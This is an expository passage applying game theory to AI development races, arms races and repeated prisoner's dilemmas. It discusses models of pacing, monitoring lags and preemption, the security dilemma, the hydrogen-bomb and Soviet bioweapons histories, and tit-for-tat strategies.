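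The leader has this option only because it has a lead. If the firms are level and one will race forever, the other cannot reduce the risk by slowing down, since the racing firm alone determines how far capability outruns safety. The slower firm would face the same risk and earn lower profits.

Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because the firms then give up less growth to keep capability level with safety. If g were 0.8 in this example and the hazard were constant at 0.9, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and only pacing would remain. But when capability is already far above safety, a pause leaves the firms exposed to the hazard until safety catches up. If the gap is large enough, they prefer to keep racing even under the pacing strategy.

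### Progress that a rival cannot see

A firm can respond to a rival's acceleration only after noticing it. AI companies often use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. The rival sees the new capability only at deployment, when it also starts to earn profits and create risk.

Suppose two firms are pacing and one secretly starts to race. Its rival keeps pacing for L units of time, then discovers the breach and races too. By then the first firm has a lead of (1 − g)L, which the rival never closes. The longer the rival takes to discover the breach, the larger the lead and the reward for racing first.

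Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag is. At or above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any lag. In between, if the hazard has a ceiling below (1 − g)α, pacing survives only when the lag is no longer than a critical value, L*.

For example, with the earlier numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9 at any distance above safety, pacing together is worth 0.400 to each firm and racing together is worth 0.345.

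| Lag before the rival notices | Value of breaking away from a pacing rival |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 |
| 0.25 | 0.377 |
| 0.61 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.410 |
| The rival never notices | 0.417 |

L* is therefore about 0.61. The units of time are abstract, so this doesn't correspond to any number of months.

With a longer lag, a firm does better by racing whether its rival paces or races. Yet both firms still do better if both pace (0.400) than if both race (0.345). Fudenberg and Koh don't put it this way, but a long lag restores the prisoner's dilemma. If neither firm ever notices what the other does, the payoffs are T = 0.417, R = 0.400, P = 0.345 and S = 0.256, just as if each had chosen its speed once and for all. With a short lag, the same firms with the same technology would have good reason to pace as long as each expected the other to.

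Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), an organisation that tests AI systems, track it from inside. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, more knowledge of capabilities could raise the risk, but the teams in that model could not respond to what they learned, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can.

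The lag that an agreement can tolerate may shrink over time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind, with prisoner's dilemma payoffs of T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1.0 and S = 0.6. If the leader discovers a secret advance in time, it resumes development and both countries get P. The follower gains nothing by cheating once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%, because a 32% chance of 1.0 and a 68% chance of 3.2 give an expected payoff of roughly R.

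"In time" means before the follower catches up. At the start of the pause, catching up would take a cheating follower 12 months, twice the original lead, because most of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and fewer of these remain as the gap closes. But both countries' computing power keeps growing during the pause, so after one year a cheating follower would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years only 5.7.

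Monitoring must therefore become more intensive, and eventually it costs more than the countries gain by cooperating. In Gan's main example, this happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to about 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

These dates illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts, because Gan assumes the countries' payoffs. The value of cheating is especially uncertain. In the same example, a follower that overtook the paused leader would still reach the final milestone second if the leader restarted on schedule, so cheating is worth 3.2 only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

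### A rival that might never stop

Even a firm that can see its rival clearly may doubt that the rival will respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this doubt in *Racing to Ruin*. In their model, stopping is permanent, and a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. Each firm is either rational or of a type that never stops, whatever its interests. Disaster is likely enough that a rational firm prefers to stop if its rival does.

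In their numerical example, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm per unit of its current profit. Racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping alone while the rival races forever is worth 0.74. If news that a firm has stopped takes an average of two units of time to reach its rival, the firm that stops first gets 3.24 against a rational rival, which stops when the news arrives.

A firm that stops first therefore risks losing 0.44 for the chance to gain 2.07, which is worthwhile if its rival is at least 17% likely to be rational. Stopping at an agreed moment requires less trust. Each firm is tempted to carry on until it has proof that the other has stopped, but it loses by waiting, so the agreement can hold if the rival is at least 9% likely to be rational.

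These two percentages separate three zones:

- Below 9%, both firms race forever in every equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
- From 9% to 17%, rational firms may stop at once or race forever, and both outcomes are equilibria.
- Above 17%, stopping at once is still an equilibrium, and the chance that two rational firms race forever has an upper limit that falls as trust rises. If each firm is 50% likely to be rational, the limit is about 4%.

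So in this example, even an 80% chance that a rival is a fanatic that will never stop isn't enough to justify racing. The thresholds are low because a continued race soon ends in disaster, so a firm has little to lose by stopping. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, the chance needed to justify stopping first would rise from 17% to 38%.

Faster news does not always help here. If each firm is only about 8% likely to be rational, the firms can still stop together when the average delay is longer than about 2.3. When it is between 0.56 and 2.3, they race forever in every equilibrium, because each loses little by waiting for proof and neither will stop without it. Below 0.56, stopping becomes possible again, since a firm that stops first can expect a quick response from a rational rival. This exception applies only to firms with very little trust in each other, but it means that better monitoring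 could briefly make matters worse.

### A rival that is certain to deploy

The strongest case for racing assumes that the rival will certainly go ahead. David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* relies on this assumption in claiming that the size of a catastrophe is irrelevant to the decision to deploy AGI.

In Tan's model, the first player to deploy AGI ends the race. The system works safely with probability π, in which case the deployer gets a prize worth V. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player D. Only the deployer pays the investment cost, I. If the winner takes everything, the two payoffs are:

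- From deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I.
- From letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels it and leaves πV − I, so a player should deploy first whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

If V = 100, I = 10, D = 1,000 and π = 0.6, deploying first is worth 60 − 400 − 10 = −350, and letting the rival deploy first is worth −400. Deploying first is better by 50, although both players would be far better off if nobody deployed. If D rises to 10,000, the payoffs become −3,950 and −4,000, and the difference is still 50.

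Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes large enough to make a player deploy before its rival but too small to make deployment worthwhile in itself. With these numbers, it runs from about 17 to 683. Raising D to 10,000 extends it to 6,683, so a worse catastrophe widens the range of prizes for which players deploy at an expected loss. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, similarly find that above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

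The probability of a catastrophe doesn't cancel in the same way as its size. A deployer whose system fails loses the prize, so deploying first becomes less attractive as π, the probability that the system doesn't fail, gets lower. With V = 100 and I = 10, deploying first is no longer better once π falls below 0.1.

### When each player thinks itself safer

The loss also stops cancelling if the players differ in how safely they would deploy. If a player estimates its own chance of success as π_self and its rival's as π_rival, the advantage of deploying first is π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival). Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. It is the amount by which, by the player's estimate, deploying before a less careful rival reduces the expected loss from a catastrophe.

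If a player puts its own chance at 0.6 and its rival's at 0.5, the premium is 100 and the total advantage rises from 50 to 150. This player would deploy first even if the prize were worthless. The premium grows with D, so a player who fears disaster more has a stronger reason to hurry.

Both players can reason this way at once, as the leaders of AI companies often seem to. Each sees a premium of 100, but they can't both be the safer one. If they are equally safe, neither reduces the danger by going first. Rushing may increase the danger, because in Tan's model π rises with the time spent on safety research.

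The same formula can also imply that a player should stand aside. Suppose a player estimates its rival's chance of success at 0.6 and its own at 0.5. Its advantage from deploying first is 50 − 10 − 100 = −60, so it should let the rival go ahead. When D is 1,000, a shortfall of about five percentage points is enough to make standing aside the better choice. Anyone who relies on the saviour premium should therefore be able to say what evidence would persuade them that the rival was safer.

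### How certain must the rival's deployment be?

All these results assume that the rival will deploy if the player waits. We can relax that assumption by extending Tan's model so that, when the player waits, the rival deploys only with probability ρ. If the rival doesn't deploy either, each player gets 0.

Waiting is now worth −ρ(1 − π)D, or −400ρ with the original numbers. Deploying is still worth −350, so it is better only if ρ is above 0.875. A player who is 80% sure that the rival will deploy should wait. If D is 10,000, the threshold rises to 0.9875, so the worse the catastrophe, the surer a player must be that the rival will deploy before deploying too.

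The next table shows how large the prize must be to justify deploying first, with I = 10 and π = 0.6.

| Chance that the rival deploys | Prize needed if D = 1,000 | Prize needed if D = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 683 | 6,683 |
| 0.5 | 350 | 3,350 |
| 0.875 | 100 | 850 |
| 1 | 17 | 17 |

D is irrelevant only when the rival is certain to deploy. At the other extreme, where the rival never deploys, the result matches Tan's account of nuclear deterrence. In that account, each side's ability to retaliate deters the other, so a country that refrains from striking first survives, and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. The nuclear standoff and the AGI race, which Tan presents as opposites, are cases of the same model with different values of ρ.

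The threshold is lower for a player that believes it is safer than its rival. If it puts its own chance of deploying safely at 0.6 and its rival's at 0.5, waiting is worth −500ρ, so deploying is better once ρ is above 0.7. As D grows, this threshold rises only to 0.8. With these estimates, even a player that cares only about avoiding catastrophe should go first if it is more than 80% sure that the less careful rival would otherwise deploy. The rival's likely deployment then gives that player a good reason to deploy, provided both estimates are sound.

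If both players can wait, the original numbers describe an assurance game. Each gets 0 if both wait, −350 by deploying alone and −400 by waiting while the other deploys. If both try to deploy at once and each is equally likely to be first, each gets −375 on average. If each is sure the other will deploy, both will deploy, and each will be 375 worse off on average than if both had waited.

In Abraham and colleagues' model, a large enough risk makes mutual restraint stable. Tan attributes the contrast with their work to the stage of the race. They consider countries that have yet to choose whether to accelerate, whereas Tan considers a race already under way, in which the opponent's acceleration is the default. Tan's assumption may fit the last days before deployment, when neither side has time to influence the other. But a rival that is accelerating today will not necessarily deploy an unsafe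 system later. Tan also accepts that if reliable monitoring showed that a rival could not deploy for a long time, the leader could put safety first. The danger would return as the rival came close to deployment.

### Whether greater danger deters

The two models disagree less than they seem to, because their results are partly about different things. Fudenberg and Koh find that a higher hazard (a more likely disaster) favours pacing, while Tan finds that a larger loss (a worse disaster) makes no difference.

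The more important difference is what restraint achieves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows to the safe pace removes the risk until its rival catches up, and perhaps permanently if the rival then slows down too, whereas in Tan's, waiting doesn't change the risk. Fudenberg and Koh reach a conclusion like Tan's when their firms are level and one will race forever. The other firm should then race however high the hazard is, because it can't reduce the hazard.

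Danger therefore deters a player to the extent that the player's own restraint would reduce the danger. This is also why a state in Roussel and colleagues' model may pause while its rival races, because the pausing state might still win safely.

A high level of danger can prolong a race if stopping does not remove the danger. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider a technology that leaves a permanent risk of collapse after development ends. Suppose the discount rate is 0.05 and one more step of development would add 0.02 to the yearly hazard. If the existing hazard is 0.05, the step reduces a firm's future value by about 20%. If the existing hazard is 0.35, the step reduces it by only about 5%, because the firm already expects a shorter future. A firm that expects the step to raise its profits by 10% would stop in the first case and continue in the second.

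Tan predicts that a "warning shot", an AI disaster short of extinction, would not by itself slow the race, and might speed it up if each player thinks itself safer. The first part holds if the disaster changes only the players' estimates of D and the rival remains certain to deploy. But a disaster could also make the rival more cautious. If D is 1,000, a fall in ρ from 0.95 to 0.85 would make waiting the better choice.

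## Defecting for fear that the other will

Two players in an assurance game may both defect even though neither wants to, because holding back is worth the risk only if a player is confident enough that the other will hold back too.

### How much confidence cooperation needs

Let p be the probability that the other player cooperates. Cooperating is then worth pR + (1 − p)S on average, and defecting pT + (1 − p)P. Cooperating is better when p(R − T) is greater than (1 − p)(P − S), or:

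p > (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T))

P − S is what a player loses by cooperating with a defector, and R − T is what a player loses by defecting against a cooperator. For the assurance game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the formula gives one third, which matches the earlier result.

In the two-developer race, a fast developer beats a careful one nine times in ten, and a fast winner causes a disaster one time in ten. If C is again the harm from a disaster as a multiple of the prize, then P − S is 0.35 − 0.01C and R − T is 0.09C − 0.31.

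| C | P − S | R − T | Confidence needed to be careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 86% |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 68% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 30% |
| 20 | 0.15 | 1.49 | 9% |

Every row is an assurance game, but when C is 4, a developer that is 80% sure its rival will be careful still does better by racing. When C is 10, a developer that is only 35% sure does better by being careful. Anyone who gives distrust as the reason for racing therefore needs to estimate the harm from a disaster as well as how likely the rival is to race.

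### The security dilemma

Confidence is hard to build when one side's precautions frighten the other. The political scientist Robert Jervis made this problem central to the study of arms races. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), he defines the dilemma as the fact that many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whatever Britain intended.

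Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more than anything else. A stag hunter who will starve if he eats nothing today may chase the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. His S in the formula is very low. If S in the earlier assurance game fell from 0 to −3, the confidence needed to cooperate would rise from one third to two thirds. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does before responding.

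Governments make the dilemma worse when they assume that their good intentions are obvious. In 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the US Senate that only a country planning aggression had any reason to fear the new NATO treaty. A government that believes this will take a rival's alarm as proof that the rival is planning aggression, and the rival can make the same mistake in return. Jervis also warns of the opposite error. British leaders in the 1930s were so worried about provoking an insecure Germany that they treated Hitler as if he had only limited grievances.

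### Whether fear feeds on itself

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) describes a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot. Schelling uses the scene to ask whether each side's fear of the other's fear can make a small risk of attack grow.

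Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, gives each side 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for suffering one and 0 if both attack at once. This is an assurance game in which each side does better by attacking only if the other is more than 50% likely to attack. He then adds a known probability that each side will attack by mistake or irrationally. If that probability is 20% on both sides, neither attacks on purpose, and each side's chance of attacking stays at 20%. If it is 80% for one side, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first, foreseeing this, attacks too. In this model, fear either adds nothing to the original risk or makes war certain, so it never raises a 20% risk to 30%.

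Schelling did find a gradual spiral in a different model, where fear changes the chance of an accident. A warning system that misses fewer real attacks also raises more false alarms, and a false alarm can start a war. As one side becomes more afraid, it makes its system more sensitive, which gives the other a reason to do the same. Both would be safer with less sensitive systems, but neither can easily check how much evidence the other requires before it fires. Schelling suggests that the richer side might even gain by paying for improvements to its enemy's warning system.

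### How a small doubt spreads

Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) traces the spiral to uncertainty about motives. In its model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, each gets 0. A government that holds back while its rival builds loses d. A government that builds pays a cost, c, which only it knows, and gains µ if its rival holds back.

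The cost of building is always lower than d, so any government would build if it were sure its rival would. If its cost is above µ, it would rather that neither built. If its cost is below µ, it builds regardless of what its rival does, which makes it a committed builder.

For example, let costs be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, with d = 120 and µ = 1. Only 1% of governments are committed builders, and in 98% of pairs there is none. But a government should build if its cost is below 1 + 119 times the chance that its rival builds. The argument then runs as follows:

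1. Committed builders will build, so the chance is at least 1%, and any government with a cost below 2.19 should build too.
2. The chance is therefore at least 2.19%, which raises the cutoff to about 3.6.
3. The next step raises it to about 5.3, and each later step raises it further.
4. After ten steps from the original 1%, the cutoff is about 30, and after seventeen it is above 100.

So every government builds, even those with a cost of 99, which would have lost almost nothing by trusting a peaceful rival. The steps are stages of reasoning that both governments can go through before either has built anything.

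Baliga and Sjöström call the requirement for this result the multiplier condition. It holds if F(c) × d is at least c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the chance that a government's cost is below c. Universal arming is then the only equilibrium, however small µ is. If the condition fails and µ is small enough, some governments may refrain from arming. In the example, universal arming would be possible but not inevitable if no government had a cost between 1 and 3. The argument would stop at the first step, because a cutoff of about 2.2 would lead no additional governments to arm.

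The condition holds only if each government is very uncertain about the other's cost. If each were nearly sure that the other's cost was close to some known figure well above µ, the chain of reasoning would fail. Real officials may also not reason through seventeen steps, or expect their rivals to. The model shows that a tiny chance of facing a committed builder can start an arms race, but doesn't show that it usually does.

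It also suggests a remedy, since the spread requires both governments to be in doubt. If one government's cost became public, there is a 98% chance in the example that it would be above 2.19. That government could then safely hold back, and so could any rival that was not a committed builder. One government can therefore stop the spread by revealing its own reluctance, even if it learns nothing new about the other.

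### When talk can stop the spread

A promise is a poor substitute for such openness. Every government in the model, even a committed builder, wants its rival to stay unarmed and so has a reason to sound peaceful. If they all do, their words carry no information. Baliga and Sjöström prove that a simple scheme in which tougher governments admit to being hawks and the rest call themselves doves also fails, because it leads to an arms race with certainty.

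They nevertheless find a way for talk to work, in which governments fall into three groups according to cost. Those with the lowest costs, the "very tough", call themselves doves and then build. "Normal" governments, with the highest costs, also call themselves doves, but hold back if the rival calls itself a dove too. The "fairly tough", whose costs are in between, call themselves hawks. Two hawks both hold back, while a hawk and a dove both build.

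A fairly tough government is willing to admit to being a hawk because it cares most about matching its rival's choice, and the admission removes all doubt about what the rival will do. Because fairly tough governments don't call themselves doves, there is also a gap in the costs of those that do, like the one between 1 and 3 above. A normal government can therefore risk holding back when its rival also says it is a dove.

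Under their equations, with the numbers used above, about 15% of governments are very tough, 5% are fairly tough and 80% are normal. The chance that neither government builds rises from zero without talk to about 63% with it. In another 24% of cases, a very tough government arms against a normal one that trusted it. If µ fell to 0.01, so that only one government in ten thousand was a committed builder, the chance that neither built would be about 95%.

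Talk makes this outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it, because both sides may ignore what they hear. It can't help if committed builders are common, if the advantage of striking first is large enough to make the game a prisoner's dilemma, or if the warning system is faulty. Baliga and Sjöström give Hitler as an example of an insincere dove. In 1935 he signed an agreement limiting the German fleet to 35% of the British one, without intending to keep it.

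### The hydrogen bomb, 1949 and 1950

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Two months later, the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission met to consider an all-out effort to build the "Super", a hydrogen bomb hundreds of times as powerful as existing atomic bombs. The General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but none of the eight members present supported such an effort.

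Members of the General Advisory Committee disagreed about whether American restraint on the hydrogen bomb should depend on the Soviet Union. The six-member majority, including the chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, wanted an unqualified, unilateral commitment never to build it. The minority, physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing" but favored a conditional commitment, linked to an invitation to other countries to pledge the same. They thought the United States could probably detect another power's test even without inspections.

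The majority gave three answers to the argument that the Russians might succeed. They said that it was by no means certain the Russians would do so within a decade, that an American programme would not deter them from trying, and that if they used such a bomb, the United States could retaliate to comparable effect with its large stock of atomic bombs.

The last answer doesn't depend on predicting whether the Soviets would hold back. If atomic bombs were enough to deter a Soviet hydrogen bomb, the United States would lose little by being the only side without one. P − S would then be small, and the United States could hold back without much confidence that the Soviets would too. Supporters of the Super thought the loss would be enormous. Jervis quotes their view that "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." The two camps could therefore have disagreed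 about whether to build the bomb even if they agreed on how likely the Soviets were to build one.

Few of those consulted could judge how large the loss would be. George Kennan, a senior State Department adviser on the question, never knew how many atomic bombs the United States had, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books.

President Truman decided on 31 January 1950 to continue work on the hydrogen bomb. R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official who attended the meeting, later recalled that Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build one. When they said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice. But Truman had asked only about ability, so the answer left open whether the Soviet Union would build the bomb regardless of what the United States did. A directive he issued that day, quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, still referred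 to the "possible thermonuclear bomb capability" of the Soviet Union.

In the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman told the public that work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. His government had not first proposed the minority's pledge to Moscow. Four days before the decision, the physicist Klaus Fuchs had confessed in writing to spying for the Soviet Union. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) reports that the revelations definitely influenced a second directive six weeks later, ordering an all-out programme.

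Later evidence mostly supports the forecast that the Soviet Union would go ahead. A Soviet team that included the physicist Andrei Sakharov had been working on a hydrogen bomb since 1948. The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear device in 1953 and a much more powerful two-stage bomb in 1955, so the majority was wrong to doubt that it would succeed within ten years. In his memoirs, Sakharov judged that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin and his circle, who would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness and tried to exploit it.

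Sakharov's judgement deserves weight because he knew the programme from the inside and had become a critic of the Soviet state. But he was not involved in Stalin's decisions in 1949, and he was predicting the response to an offer nobody made. The American programme also influenced the Soviet one. Reports from Fuchs on American work had helped prompt the creation of Sakharov's team, and less than four weeks after Truman's announcement the Soviet government ordered work on two designs. It is therefore safer to say that the Soviet Union would have built a hydrogen bomb anyway than that it would have built one as quickly.

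Even a correct forecast did not settle whether the United States should start at once. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), the physicist Herbert York, who directed an American nuclear weapons laboratory in the 1950s, examined what would have happened if the United States had waited. He thought that without an American programme the Soviet two-stage test would probably have come in 1957 or 1958, though in the worst plausible case it would still have come in 1955. The United States would have recognised the Soviet test of 1953 as partly thermonuclear, and could then have started its own programme with much better computers.

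York had the benefit of hindsight. In January 1950, nobody knew how long the Soviet Union would take, or that American scientists would find a workable design the following year. His argument is still useful because it identifies the relevant comparison, between building immediately and building once there was evidence of a Soviet advance. *In any light*, by Galison and Bernstein, quotes a 1945 letter in which Edward Teller, the bomb's leading advocate, conceded that such a weapon could be delayed by some years, though not prevented. Whether the delay was worthwhile depended on what governments might do with the time.

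The belief that a Soviet hydrogen bomb was inevitable also won over some opponents. According to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*, it was largely why Oppenheimer reversed his position after the bomb proved feasible in 1951.

### Biological weapons, 1969 to 1992

In November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States destroyed its stocks and limited itself to defensive research. American officials assumed that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme, though they knew little about it.

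They had reasons to give up biological weapons whatever the Soviet Union did. The weapons were slow and unpredictable, American nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, and an American programme might show poorer countries a cheap way to kill large numbers of people. On this view S was at least as high as P, so the United States did better without the weapons even when it expected the Soviet Union to keep its own.

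A forecast that the Soviet Union would break the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention would have been right. The convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. After signing it, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the programme had continued in breach of the convention.

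This record is strong evidence that a good example or an unverified promise will not restrain a determined rival, but much weaker evidence that the United States should have kept its own weapons. An American arsenal would not have removed the Soviet one, and could have deterred its use only by adding to the existing nuclear threat. The Soviet breach gave the United States better reasons to invest in intelligence, vaccines and inspection than to match the programme.

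Soviet officials, for their part, wrongly expected the United States to keep a secret biological weapons programme. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later emigrated to the United States, said he had believed this until he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991. American intelligence may have encouraged the belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former US diplomat, reported in 2000 that the United States had used double agents to convince Moscow that it still had a secret programme. It is unclear how much this belief influenced Soviet leaders and how much they used it as an excuse for their own programme.

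### Forecasts that make themselves true

If the United States had responded to its suspicions by secretly resuming work, the Soviet forecast would have come true and looked well founded. The same thing can happen in the race model. When C is 10, a developer will be careful only if it is at least about 30% confident that its rival will be too. If two developers are each 20% confident, both race and each gets −0.55. If they are each 40% confident, both are careful and each gets 0.5. The developers have the same preferences in both cases, but the outcome confirms their pessimism in the first and their optimism in the second.

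A player has an excuse for defecting, as a matter of self-interest, if the best evidence it could reasonably get leaves its confidence that the rival will cooperate below the threshold. The excuse holds even if the rival was equally reluctant to defect, because the player couldn't have known that. But a player has no such excuse if it caused the rival's fear or passed up an easy way to find out what the rival wanted.

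Sometimes a government never considers that both sides might hold back. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards the Persian-Afghan border, where Russia might build one too. The memorandum compared the outcomes if only Britain built, if only Russia built and if both did, but did not mention the possibility that neither would. It concluded that Britain should build.

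The pledge Fermi and Rabi proposed in 1949 would have been one way to test the forecast about the hydrogen bomb. It would have meant some delay, but the United States would still have had its atomic bombs and some prospect of detecting a Soviet test during that time. If Moscow had refused, Truman would have had much better evidence than his advisers' answer about whether the Soviets could build the bomb. He would have learned less if Moscow had accepted, because a government committed to building the bomb would have accepted too.

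## Defecting in reply: retaliation in repeated play

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the other player's defection adds nothing to the case for defecting. But if two players will meet again, each can make cooperation worthwhile for the other by threatening to defect in reply. Defecting because the other player defected first can then help keep both cooperating.

### When the threat is enough

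Suppose two players repeat the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and neither knows which round will be the last. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the present one. It is lower if the player is impatient or the game may end soon. For a patient player in a game with a 10% chance of ending after each round, δ is 0.9.

The harshest threat is to cooperate until the other player defects and then to defect forever, a strategy called grim trigger. Against it, a player who always cooperates gets R in every round, worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects gets T once and P in every later round, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when:

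δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With these payoffs the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. In the two-developer race with C at 1, it would be about 0.59 if the developers kept racing for new prizes.

The threat is credible because defecting is the best response once each player expects the other to defect forever. For the same reason, it is also an equilibrium for both players to defect from the first round, however much they value the future. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If the players know which round is last, cooperation is impossible, at least for perfectly rational players. Both defect in the last round because nobody can retaliate afterward. Since they will defect then whatever happens earlier, neither can deter defection in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

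### Tit-for-tat

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod held two tournaments in which computer programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes both. In the first, each of 14 programs played all the others, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. The second tournament drew 63 entries and used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each pair played five matches of 63 to 308 rounds, and the entrants did not know the lengths. Tit-for-tat, entered by Anatol Rapoport, won again.

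Axelrod thought tit-for-tat succeeded because it is never the first to defect, retaliates, returns to cooperation when the opponent does, does not try to outscore the opponent, and is easy to understand. Tit-for-tat can't outscore its opponent in a match, because it defects only after the opponent has. It won on average score by getting many opponents to cooperate.

Knight and colleagues got the surviving programs working again and replayed the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the replays. Most of the rest went to a program by Otto Borufsen that plays much like tit-for-tat but can end cycles of retaliation. When each move had a 1% chance of being reversed, tit-for-tat finished behind Borufsen's program, which came only tenth. No original entry ranked above 16th in an error-free tournament of 272 programs.

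Programs in the original field cooperated unusually often, in 75% of their moves, partly because many entrants knew that tit-for-tat had won the first tournament. The tournaments are therefore good evidence that reciprocity does well among players who are mostly willing to cooperate, but weaker evidence for tit-for-tat in particular.

Tit-for-tat also deters defection less than grim trigger does. A player facing it can defect once, cooperate through one round of retaliation and then return to mutual cooperation. The player gets 5 and then 0 in those two rounds, instead of 3 and 3, and so gains by defecting unless δ is at least (T − R)/(R − S), or two thirds.

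### What one mistake does

Tit-for-tat's main weakness appears when both players use it and one makes a mistake. Suppose Row means to cooperate but defects by accident. Column defects in the next round, Row copies that defection in the round after, and they keep taking turns defecting. Each now averages 2.5 per round instead of 3.

A second mistake may end the feud or make it worse. If the player whose turn it is to defect cooperates by accident, both go back to cooperating. If the player whose turn it is to cooperate defects by accident, both start defecting, and only another mistake can get them out. When mistakes in the two directions are equally likely, the players in the long run spend half of their rounds taking turns defecting, a quarter both cooperating and a quarter both defecting. Each player's average payoff per round is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25. Rarer mistakes don't raise this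 average, because feuds then start less often but last longer.

If mistakes only ever turned cooperation into defection, the two players would do even worse, because they would end up defecting for good, with 1 each. The 2025 study *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* found a similar fragility more generally in fixed rules that react only to the other player's last move. Under these rules, any chance of error removed the advantage that repetition gives to cooperation.

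### Generosity and contrition

One way to shorten feuds is to forgive some defections at random. Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the other player cooperates, but retaliates against only two thirds of defections. After a single mistake, two such players retaliate twice in total, on average, before they return to cooperation.

With these payoffs, the forgiveness rate can safely be at most one third, even for players who value the future as much as the present. A player who defects once gains 2 immediately, then has a two-thirds chance of losing 3 in the next round, an expected loss of 2. At a higher forgiveness rate, an occasional deliberate defection would gain more than it lost on average.

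The other repair is to track who was at fault. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, analyse contrite tit-for-tat, which Robert Sugden had proposed in 1986. Each player is in good or bad standing. A player who defects without provocation falls into bad standing and regains good standing by cooperating. A player in good standing who defects against someone in bad standing stays in good standing. A contrite tit-for-tat player defects when they are in good standing and the other player is not, and otherwise cooperates.

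In the table below, C stands for cooperation and D for defection, with Row's move first. Row's defection in round 2 is an accident.

| Round | Both play tit-for-tat | Both play contrite tit-for-tat | Standing after the round, under the contrite rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, C | Both good |
| 2 | D, C | D, C | Row bad, Column good |
| 3 | C, D | C, D | Both good |
| 4 | D, C | C, C | Both good |
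| 5 | C, D | C, C | Both good |

The moves in round 3 are the same under both rules. Under tit-for-tat, Row treats Column's defection like any other and defects in return. Under the contrite rule, Row recognises it as a reply to its own offence and does not retaliate.

Accepting the punishment is also in Row's interest. If Row defected again in round 3, it would get 1 rather than 0, but it would stay in bad standing and have to wait another round to get back to 3. Cooperating is better if 3δ is more than 1, so δ only has to be above one third.

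Sugden showed that when players occasionally make the wrong move, contrite tit-for-tat is evolutionarily stable, meaning that no rare alternative can spread in a population that uses it. Boyd (1989) gives a general reason in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*. If mistakes are always possible, any sequence of moves can occur, so a rule that is the best reply to itself after every sequence is stable. A modified tit-for-tat meets this condition, but so does unconditional defection.

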